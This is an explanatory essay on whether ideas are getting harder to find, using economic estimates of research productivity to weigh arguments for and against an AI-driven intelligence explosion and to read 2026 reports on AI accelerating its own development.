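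But most of these additional doctorates did not lead to research. In the first group of precocious youth, about four fifths of women's doctorates and two thirds of men's were in law, medicine or other health fields. Only 1.4 percent of the women had a doctorate in mathematics, engineering, computing or the physical sciences, compared with 5.6 percent of the men. Education gave able women access to demanding professions, but the number of people it added to the fields that produce most patents was far smaller than the rise in doctorates.

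## The growth of the American research workforce since 1930

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research effort rose about 23-fold, and employers recruited from a population with more schooling and higher test scores. Productivity growth did not rise. This may be the sceptics' best evidence that neither more researchers nor more capable ones sped up discovery, but whether they did depends on how fast technology would have advanced without the extra researchers.

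### How to count research effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured American research effort by dividing investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Most of that investment is research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films. If a country spends $100 million and the average graduate earns $50,000, its research effort is 2,000 people, even if some of the money paid for equipment.

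They then calculated research productivity by dividing each decade's average growth in total factor productivity by the research effort. If growth of 2 percent a year first takes 1,000 researchers and later takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. By this measure, it fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. The 23-fold rise in research effort accounts for most of the fall, and slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

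At that rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. Effort rose by only 4.3 percent a year, doubling about every 16 years, and growth gradually slowed.

Research effort here is spending divided by graduates' pay, so gains in ability that raise pay equally don't count as extra effort. Suppose every graduate becomes twice as productive and earns twice as much. A laboratory with the same staff then spends twice as much on pay, but its measured research effort stays the same, and any extra discoveries appear as higher research productivity. The 41-fold fall in research productivity therefore already includes any help from better minds. If researchers had become twice as effective, the work itself would have become 82 times harder.

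### Chips, crops and medicine

National figures can mislead because a growing economy also makes more kinds of products. If the numbers of researchers and products both double, each product has as many researchers as before, and research on each one may be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at narrower fields where they could measure progress directly.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
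|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years over the period, a pattern known as Moore's Law. To measure the research effort behind this, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment suppliers. The 18-fold figure depends on which spending is counted, and other reasonable choices give figures from 8-fold to 26-fold. The estimate would be too high if the early records left out companies that later disappeared, so Bloom's team included firms such as Fairchild. Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

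Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. The crop figures in the table count only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues added research on pesticides and other crop protection, the fall in research productivity for corn shrank from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rose.

The medical figures are rougher because Bloom and colleagues had no reliable record of spending on heart disease and cancer research. They measured effort by the number of published clinical trials instead. In 1985, each cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 Americans. By 2006, that had fallen to just over one year. But trials vary in size, and researchers may simply be publishing more of them. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then less productive, which suggests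 that research in a field can get easier for a while.

These cases make it hard to explain the national trend as a side effect of having more products. Research productivity also fell at most of the publicly traded companies that Bloom and colleagues examined. It rose at only about 12 percent of the 469 firms they could follow for three decades.

### Growth with a fixed number of researchers

To see what the extra researchers contributed, compare American growth with what it would have been if research effort had stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues use a formula that makes this possible:

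growth rate = a × S × A^(−b)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and a is a constant. The number b measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. If b is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If b is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the percentage growth each researcher produces.

For growth to stay constant, research effort has to grow b times as fast as technology. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent, so b for chips is 7 / 35 = 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year and technology grew by about 1.5 percent, so b is above 3. The 2017 paper gives 3.4, and the version published in a journal (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives 3.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)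 reports that b is 2.4 if some of the additional research duplicates other work.

Suppose that technology, A, starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 percent a year, b is 3.1, and research effort stops rising. Each improvement makes the next one harder, so growth slows. With fixed effort, A^3.1 rises by the same amount every year, 3.1 × 0.02 = 0.062. After 70 years it has risen from 1 to 5.34. Growth is then 2 / 5.34 = 0.37 percent a year, and technology has reached 5.34^(1/3.1) = 1.72.

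| Years with fixed effort | Annual growth | Technology with fixed effort | Technology with steady 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 70 | 0.4% | 1.7 | 4.0 |

If the formula is right, technology became 4 times as good with the additional researchers and would have become only 1.7 times as good without them. Because growth stayed at 2 percent, someone who looked only at the growth rate might conclude that they had achieved nothing. Setting b to 2.4 changes little, since technology would still have become only 1.8 times as good with fixed effort.

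The formula also implies that an improvement in ability would change the growth rate only slightly. Suppose every researcher gradually becomes twice as effective over 70 years, while the number of researchers rises as it did before. Technology eventually reaches 2^(1/3.1), or 1.25, times the level it would have reached otherwise. A 25 percent gain is worth having, but it adds only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth over those 70 years. Average productivity growth varies by more than that from one decade to the next, so nobody could detect the effect in national statistics.

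This weakens the claim that better minds had no effect, but it doesn't support the idea that they would produce runaway growth. With b at 3.1, doubling every researcher's effectiveness adds about as much progress as 11 ordinary years. The calculation takes the number and ability of researchers as given, so it leaves out any increase in either that results from their discoveries.

### Whether the formula is right

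The calculation assumes that research causes growth in the way the formula describes. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) points out that neither the paper by Bloom and colleagues nor its data support this assumption. A reader who rejects the assumption has little reason to trust the estimate of b, or even the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find.

Research effort rose while productivity growth stayed flat, which could have happened even if research had no effect. Suppose productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year only because workers kept moving to better-run firms, while research effort rose 23-fold. Dividing the growth rate of research effort by that of productivity would still give a b of about 3, although technology would have advanced just as quickly with no additional researchers. The national figures would look the same if research were essential and problems kept getting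 harder, so they can't show which is true.

The evidence that research matters must therefore come from elsewhere. Research clearly mattered for chips, because packing more transistors onto a chip takes deliberate work. The Finnish study of technical universities also suggests that additional engineers produced more patents. This evidence makes it very unlikely that research had no effect, but it doesn't establish that b is 3.1 rather than, say, 1.5.

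The estimates of Klüppel and Knott (2023) give a very different answer. According to Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Klüppel and Knott measured research productivity more directly and found no sign that existing knowledge makes progress harder. Their estimates put b in the formula between −0.02 and −0.24, so progress gets slightly easier as technology improves. If growth starts at 2 percent and research effort stays fixed for 70 years, the same calculation makes technology between 4.1 and 5.5 times as good, so holding effort fixed would not have slowed growth.

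Klüppel and Knott attribute the low productivity of modern research to the number of people doing it. They raise the number of researchers, S, to a power so that the flow of new ideas need not be proportional to it, and they estimate that power at −0.1. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers cuts the flow of new ideas by about 7 percent. They suggest that companies have become worse at managing research and now outsource too much of it to universities.

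Duplication and bad management could easily waste part of an increase in effort, but much less plausibly more than all of it, because a country could then speed up discovery by employing fewer scientists. The negative figure more likely means that the data can't separate the two explanations. Flat growth with rising effort is compatible with a high b, a weak effect of additional researchers, or a mixture of both.

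### Growth from gains that can't be repeated

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, used the same kind of model in a 2022 paper to work out where American growth came from. According to Almeida and colleagues' summary, American incomes grew by 2 percent a year over about 75 years, but only 0.3 percentage points of that came from population growth, which supplies more researchers even if their share of the workforce stays the same. The other 1.7 points came from better education, more efficient use of workers and other resources, and a rising share of people in research around the world.

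The 0.3 points follow from the formula. If the share of people in research is constant, research effort grows as fast as the population, about 1 percent a year. Technology then grows at that rate divided by b, which is about 3, so it grows roughly 0.3 percent a year.

The sources of the other 1.7 points have limits. People can't keep spending a larger part of their lives in education, because eventually they would have no working years left. The share of workers in research can't keep growing either. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that this share has tripled in the United States since the 1960s. A country that started with 1 percent of its workers in research would reach 81 percent after four triplings.

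Jones expects growth to fall towards 0.3 percent a year once these sources run out, and to zero if the population shrinks. He had already argued in 2002 that the steady growth of the twentieth century was a long transition between two states of the economy. On this view, growth would have been slower without rising schooling. In accounts of this kind, education contributes mainly by making ordinary workers more productive, and discovery increases mostly because more people work in research.

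Jones's accounting has the same weakness as the formula, because it assumes a value of b without testing it. If b were 1.5 instead of 3, population growth would contribute about twice as much, and less of the century's growth would have come from gains that can't be repeated. The limits on schooling and on the share of people in research would apply in either case.

### Why each researcher may achieve less

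The simplest explanation for falling research productivity is that researchers tend to start with the problems that seem to offer the most for the least effort, so the remaining problems are harder on average. But earlier discoveries also make later research easier by providing instruments, methods and theories. The number b measures the balance between these effects. In chip making, where b is 0.2, the help from earlier work nearly made up for the growing difficulty, but in the economy as a whole it apparently fell far short.

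Benjamin Jones, a different economist, proposed another explanation in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to a field, and each generation has more to learn. He found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and working in larger teams. The two trends fit together, since people who can't master a whole field have to specialise and work with other specialists.

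The growth of teams probably matters more than the later start. If a working life ends at 65, starting at 30 instead of 25 shortens it from 40 years to 35, a loss of one eighth. If an invention that once took two people now takes four, output per person halves. Together, the two effects still fall well short of a 41-fold decline. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) adds that Jones connected these trends to economic growth only through a model, not data on output.

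The burden of knowledge complicates the sceptic's argument from schooling. If scientists in 1930 could reach the frontier of their field after four years of university and their successors need ten years of training, some of the extra education only made up for there being more to learn. Schooling could then have been very useful for discovery without making researchers more productive than their predecessors.

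A third explanation is that a larger workforce includes people less suited to research. If the most able candidates become researchers first, each expansion draws on less able people. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that this lowered the average ability of American researchers by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. They define ability as how much research a person produces, which they infer from pay, not as IQ.

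Ekerdt and Wu draw partly on evidence from people who changed jobs. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs had been earning less than those who stayed. If people on the borderline between research and other work are the most likely to switch, borderline researchers are less productive than average, and hiring more of them lowers the average. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the fall in researchers' average ability to the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who went into research declined, which raised the average slightly.

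Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for such a change by dividing spending by pay, so that a less able researcher on a lower salary counts for less. According to the blog Nintil, this probably doesn't work in universities, where a mediocre academic may earn as much as a brilliant one. The method also overstates the growth in research effort if graduates in general become a less select group, because their average pay then grows more slowly than pay for a given level of ability. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, but they got similar results when they used income per person instead of graduates' pay.

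By their measure, research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. If average ability halved and their method missed the whole change, selection would explain a factor of two and leave a fourfold decline. The correction makes more difference to forecasts, because the effect of selection stops when the research share stops rising, whereas research keeps getting harder. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that separating the two effects makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which is equivalent to reducing b from 3.1 to about 1.7. With that value, 70 years of fixed research effort would have made technology about twice as good, half of what steady growth would have achieved.

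Ekerdt and Wu also assume that the distribution of ability in the whole population stayed the same from 1960 to 2017. American test scores rose for much of that time. If some of that rise was a real gain in the abilities that research requires, the average researcher's ability fell by less than 49 percent. Because they assume there was no such gain, their result can't show whether rising scores helped research.

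Studies of students show the same effect of expansion more directly. Ekerdt and Wu cite Akcigit, Pearce and Prato's finding that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially after the government expanded doctoral programmes in 2002. In a 2024 meta-analysis of Wechsler test results going back to 1939, the psychologist Bob Uttl and his colleagues estimated that the average IQ of undergraduates had fallen by about 0.2 points a year to about 102, barely above the population average.

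Wider admission alone can cause a large fall in students' average IQ. If universities admitted the top 10 percent of people by IQ, their students would average 126, compared with 112 if they admitted the top half. Real universities don't select purely on IQ, so their averages are lower, but wider admission still reduces them.

Neither result means that universities lost their best students. A university system that expands from the top tenth to the top half still teaches everyone in the top tenth, so it produces at least as many potential discoverers as before, unless larger classes or easier courses hold those students back. If undergraduates' average score fell by 2 points a decade relative to a population whose scores were rising by 3, it would still have risen by about 1 point a decade on fixed norms.

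For the same reason, expansion can still be worthwhile even if it lowers researchers' average ability. If a laboratory with 100 researchers hires another 100 who are half as productive, output per person falls by a quarter, but total output rises by half. The falling average is a reason to expect a smaller return from expansion, but it doesn't mean the country loses discoveries it would otherwise have made.

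### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so they don't count ideas directly. They accept that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Fort and colleagues therefore examine separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They use patents as a proxy for ideas and cover all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

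The first step doesn't seem to have gotten worse. Firms obtained more patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, in the 2010s than in the late 1970s. They also obtained more breakthrough patents per dollar. Fort and colleagues count a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests other inventors built on it. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and about 4.8 percent near the end.

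The choice of firms affects the result. Among publicly listed companies, ordinary patents per dollar fell, as earlier studies had found. But these companies' share of American patents also fell, from 63 to 55 percent, and invention moved away from manufacturing. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent by the 2010s.

The second step held up too. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. The growth that patents didn't explain declined, especially after 2002. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes this decline to markets, and cites research in which less productive American firms gained market share from more productive ones. A better seed, for instance, won't raise crop yields if farmers don't buy it. This explanation works less well for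 chips, because their density directly measures what the engineers achieved.

Changes at the patent office, which distorted the Dutch counts, could also have raised the number of American patents per dollar. Fort and colleagues allow for changes that affect all firms when they estimate how patents respond to spending, but the simple ratio of patents to dollars does not account for them. They also can't tell whether firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. If firms do benefit less, each idea contributes less to the economy, even though it still helps the firm that patented it.

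The two studies also cover different periods. Bloom and colleagues report a 41-fold fall, but the fall between the 1980s and the 2000s was only 1.7-fold. The earlier fall was about 24-fold, and most of it came before Fort and colleagues' data begin in 1977. Those data are good evidence against a steep decline in inventiveness since then, but they can't explain why the large increase in research between the 1930s and the 1970s didn't speed up growth.

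Some critics reject constant percentage growth as the standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that 25 doublings make a chip more than 32 million times as dense. The latest doubling therefore added far more transistors than the first, so it would be odd to expect both to take the same number of people. Measured in transistors added per researcher, chip research became far more productive. But percentages are the natural unit for the sceptic's argument, because an intelligence explosion requires at least sustained percentage growth.

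Productivity is a particularly poor measure of science. American productivity benefits from discoveries in Germany and Japan, but the measure of research effort counts only American spending. Total factor productivity also leaves out the value of a longer retirement, although American life expectancy has risen by about 1.8 years a decade since 1950. In the countries where women live longest, their life expectancy has risen by a steady 2.4 years a decade since 1840. That is a great achievement for medicine and public health, but the pace didn't increase either, even though the number of people working on it grew many times over.

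## How far the human record carries over to AI

American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s without raising productivity growth, and sceptics of an intelligence explosion expect AI research to follow the same pattern. They accept that AI will help build better AI, just as engineers use good tools to make better tools, but think each improvement will be harder to find than the last. Their opponents accept much of this history but reply that people faced limits that may not apply to software.

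### Chollet's argument from linear progress

François Chollet made the sceptics' case in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), arguing that science needs exponentially growing resources just to advance at a linear pace. He estimated that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Computers had also become a million times faster since 1960. Yet he thought nobody understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940.

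To explain this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact and took a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the remaining discoveries that offered the most impact for that effort. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

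Chollet then applied a similar decline to an AI that improves itself. In his model, each discovery speeds up the AI's work, but the discoveries shrink so fast that their total approaches a limit and progress slows towards zero. He added that the early stages could still look exponential. He chose random values because he had no data, and he warned readers to treat the model as something from a random blog.

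Chollet's simulation supports his conclusion less well than he thought. His AI model assumes that impact falls by the same factor each time. The second researcher achieved 39 percent as much as the first, so the third should have achieved 39 percent as much as the second, or about 120 points, but it achieved 246. A square-root rule, in which four times as many researchers achieve twice as much in total, fits the results much better. It predicts running totals of 801, 1,133 and 1,387, close to Chollet's 801, 1,111 and 1,357. If the total number of researchers grows exponentially, this rule makes total impact grow exponentially too, at half the rate, until the field begins to run out of discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries about AI remain.

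In his 2017 essay, Chollet added that physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics was not moving significantly faster than in 1920. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had progressed at a linear pace, but he blamed human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single AI. This explanation is weak for a field like chip making, where research productivity fell 18-fold even though dozens of companies competed and a firm with much less bureaucracy should have pulled ahead.

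Yudkowsky is more convincing about feedback in general. Chollet claimed that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice, but world economic output is a counterexample. Chollet also pointed out that factories build better factory robots and investors reinvest their profits without explosive growth. Yudkowsky replies that a nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop, so the existence of many slow loops doesn't show that a new one will be slow.

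### Thinking as one bottleneck among many

Other sceptics accept that AI may come to think far better than people but doubt that thinking is the main limit on progress. Research also needs instruments, factories, energy and time. Computers have beaten people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth slowed from more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s. Chollet went further and wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

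Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had the same computers for their experiments. He guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. Suppose a project spends a share *p* of its time on thinking and the rest on waiting for experiments. When thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the project becomes 1/(1 − p + p/1,000) times faster. A 50-fold speedup therefore requires *p* to be about 98%.

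| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |
| 98% | 48-fold |
| 99.9% | 500-fold |

So a 50-fold speed-up requires thinking to take up about 98 percent of the time. That seems too high if researchers keep running the same experiments, but Yudkowsky expects them to choose smaller ones that finish sooner. He and Chollet therefore disagree about how far better thinking can replace experiments, and neither offers evidence on that.

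The economist Bryan Caplan raises two simpler objections in *My Superintelligence Skepticism*. People with high IQs don't make themselves more intelligent, even if they study intelligence for a living, and self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. The first is weak because developers can rebuild an AI system in a way that adults can't rebuild their own brains. The second is true, but the level at which growth stops matters more. An epidemic also levels off, sometimes after infecting most of a country. Ord doubts that anyone who models intelligence explosions expects capability to become infinite. They expect a period of very fast growth that ends at some limit, which could be far above the starting point.

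Caplan adds that he will believe in superintelligence when he sees it. That is a reasonable starting point for a claim without precedent, but someone who follows this rule will have no warning of anything that happens for the first time.

### How software differs from people

Human intelligence scores rose slowly, by about three IQ points a decade, or 7.5 per 25-year generation. An AI model can help develop its successor as soon as its own training ends, and the successor may follow within months. If each round takes six months, a decade allows 20 rounds, while 20 human generations take 500 years. If each point gained leads to another 0.9 points in the next round, one initial point grows to 8.9 after 20 rounds. If it leads to 1.1 points, the total is 64. These totals are easier to tell apart than the 3.4 and 4.6 points that the same rates produce over four human generations.

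The pace of product launches is a poor guide to how long a round of self-improvement takes. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, but these were variants that balanced speed and depth differently, not four generations. Ord notes that the length of a round depends on what developers are improving. A round can take seconds for the software around a model, months for a training method, and decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly.

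Iodised salt, better food and cleaner air could only repair deficits in children. AI developers can change a system's size, structure and training, so they don't face that limit, but they may face others. Ord lists the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and a shortage of training data about things people rarely put into words. Some improvements to AI are also repairs. If a fault in a training program wastes half its computing power, fixing it can double the program's output only once.

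Yudkowsky points out that every newborn starts with none of the knowledge earlier generations built up, whereas what a computer has learned can be copied. Every new human researcher therefore faces the burden of knowledge, but developers can train a model once and then run thousands of copies with the same knowledge.

A thousand copies of an AI system may achieve less than a thousand different researchers, because the copies share the same blind spots and may try the same ideas. Even different people combine their abilities poorly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat a team of thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky suggests that speech is too slow for so many minds to work as one, and that AI systems could exchange information much faster. Faster communication would help identical copies coordinate, but it wouldn't give them different ideas.

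The twentieth-century gains also took place within a narrow range. Yudkowsky argues that nearly everyone shares the same complex brain machinery and that people differ in its details. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten (0.5¹⁰), and that person's children would rarely inherit the full set. Natural selection can hardly build up an ability whose genes are so rarely inherited together. On this view, comparing an IQ of 100 with 130 reveals little about a mind of a different design, just as studying the cleverest chimpanzee reveals little about what people can do.

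Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. Go suits this approach unusually well because its rules are exact and each game has a clear winner, which lets a program practise against itself easily, whereas a drug or a new chip needs tests in the physical world. Human intelligence varies within a narrow range, so human history is a poor guide to what very different minds could achieve, but this doesn't show that they would achieve a lot.

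In the twentieth century, research output had little effect on the number of researchers. Breeding a better corn seed, for example, didn't add anyone to the laboratory. To get more researchers, governments and companies had to hire them from a limited population.

Over longer periods, discovery did increase the number of discoverers. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Ord cites Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that, over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, so growth kept accelerating. This weakens the claim that the human loop never took off, although the acceleration was very slow and the link between discovery and population weakened as countries became rich and families became smaller. AI could restore that link, because if developers halve the computing power a model needs, the same chips can run twice as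 many copies, and all of those copies can do research.

### When growth accelerates

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" that good ideas get harder to find, so sustained acceleration is unlikely. But growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns if the number of researchers rises fast enough to make up for them. The formula that Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy shows how fast that is:

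growth rate = a × S × A^(−b)

For AI, let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a given stock of chips can do, and let S be research effort. The number b again measures how quickly progress gets harder. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same, effort is proportional to efficiency. Replacing S with A gives

growth rate = a × A^(1−b)

If b is below one, each improvement raises the growth rate. If b is one, growth stays constant. If b is above one, growth slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

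The next table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes 12 months. Each doubling takes 2^(b−1) times as long as the one before.

| b | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 3.1 | 12 months | 51 months | 221 months | 945 months |

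The square-root rule that fits Chollet's simulation corresponds to a b of 2. Each doubling takes four times as much effort as the last, so an AI that has become twice as fast still needs twice as long for the next doubling. Chollet was therefore right that his imaginary AI would not explode, but it would slow down gradually rather than stall early.

Duplicated work makes the condition stricter. Ord raises S to a power, λ, to account for researchers hindering one another. Acceleration then requires b to be below λ. For example, if doubling the number of AI researchers produces only 1.4 times as much useful work, λ is about 0.5, so b has to be below 0.5.

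With b at 0.5 and no duplication, the doubling times in the table shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Ord explains that no real system could do this, because developers have to complete one round of improvement before they can benefit from it in the next. Only a finite number of rounds fits into any period unless their length shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a week, for example, growth can become very fast but can't become infinite by a fixed date.

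Ord thinks a likely course is for growth first to accelerate as AI takes over from people and shortens each round of improvement, then to continue at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally to level off near some limit. Even without further acceleration, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

The model also assumes that AI researchers grow in number but not in ability, so it would underestimate progress if they became more able. It could overestimate progress because it assumes that all they need is computing power to run on. If they have to share chips with their experiments, useful effort may rise more slowly than efficiency.

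### Estimates of b for AI software

There is little reason to apply the economy-wide estimate of 3.1, which would rule out acceleration, to AI software. The value of b depends on the field and on the unit of progress. Chip density had a b of only 0.2 in the same country over many of the same years. If one measure of technology doubles whenever another quadruples, the first has twice the b, even though both describe the same progress. The condition for AI requires a measure that doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. Total factor productivity, the measure behind the 3.1, is not tied to the number of researchers in this way.

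We can roughly estimate b for software by comparing how fast research effort and efficiency grow. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, effort must grow b times as fast. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. If that rate was steady, b would reach one only if research effort also grew sixfold each year.

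| Assumed yearly growth in research effort | Implied b |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.39 |
| 3-fold | 0.61 |
| 6-fold | 1.00 |
| 10-fold | 1.29 |

The number of people in AI research almost certainly grew by less than sixfold a year, which suggests that b is below one. But research effort also includes computing power for experiments, which companies have increased rapidly, and counting it raises the estimate of b. If effort includes computing power, AI is also less likely to be able to raise it by itself, since better software doesn't add chips. The evidence therefore makes acceleration plausible but doesn't establish it.

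This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that AI's current effect on research is too small for acceleration, because their estimate applies while people still do part of the work, and the b condition describes what would happen if AI did all of it.

Neither estimate is enough to predict what happens later, because a field can get harder at one stage and easier at another. Ord shows that a measurement over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. When the true value is close to the threshold, even a small measurement error changes the forecast.

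### Limits that may still apply

Copying AI researchers and running them faster doesn't make the remaining problems easier. If the best ideas in AI are also the easiest to find, a million AI researchers will use them up sooner than a thousand people would. A low b in the past doesn't guarantee a low b in the future, because developers may approach the limits of a method that has worked well. They would then need a new kind of method, and there is little historical evidence about how long it takes to find one.

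Experiments may also remain slow. An improvement that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so developers may still have to pay for a long training run to test it. New chips need factories, which take time to build. Outside computing, the delays can be much longer. For example, researchers can't tell whether a drug extends life until the patients in the trial have aged. More capable AI could design better experiments and so need fewer of them, but some waiting would remain.

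AI progress could also be uneven, as the rise in human test scores was. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Performance on other tasks may level off. An AI might then become very good at writing code but remain mediocre at choosing research projects, which would limit how fast it could improve itself.

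Test scores can also rise faster than useful ability, as Flynn suspected they had in the Netherlands. If developers train an AI model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems), its score can rise without an equal improvement in other work. This is a failure of measurement invariance, as with an outdated vocabulary test, because the same score no longer indicates the same ability.

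In October 2025, AI models already did well on many benchmarks but poorly at paid work. In "Remote Labor Index", Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. At the time, there was a strong case for doubting that benchmark scores reflected useful ability.

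The case became much weaker within 13 months. Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent of the projects, compared with about 21 percent for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Dutch scores rose for thirty years without teachers noticing abler pupils, whereas AI systems improved at work that clients had paid for. This is a large gain in useful ability, but it does not show that AI can run a research programme. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the projects, and a freelance project with a clear brief is easier than deciding what to research.

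Some measures could even become infinite without a model becoming better than people at everything. Ord gives the example of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a person. If a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, its time horizon would be infinite, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

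### Conflicting evidence from 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved, and the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

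These figures help explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. Suppose the 12 percent of changes that needed no human help used to take 12 percent of engineers' time. Automating them would let the same engineers do about 14 percent more work (1/0.88 ≈ 1.14). AI also saves time on the other changes, so the gain may be larger. But if people have to plan and check most of the work, they can remain the bottleneck even when they write very little of the code.

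A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI now helps researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find faults, according to the article. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process ran without people.

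Both of Google's accounts can be true. The October finding compares recent progress with the earlier trend. Progress could have stayed on that trend because AI's help made up for harder problems, as additional researchers may have done in the American economy. Conditions may also have changed, since three more Gemini 4 models came out between Argon and the interview. The October report is still the better evidence about speed because it is based on measurements, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

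According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that progress had sped up markedly since the summer, and that AI's growing role in building its successors was an important reason. Unlike Kavukcuoglu, Amodei directly claims that progress has accelerated, but a few months is too short a period to tell whether the speed-up will last.

In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had driven the growth of AI capabilities in recent years more than additional computing power had. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. This evidence strengthens the case for a rapid loop of software self-improvement, since developers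 can improve algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the sceptics' view that ideas alone don't determine the speed of progress. The importance of algorithms also doesn't establish how many of the improvements came from AI.

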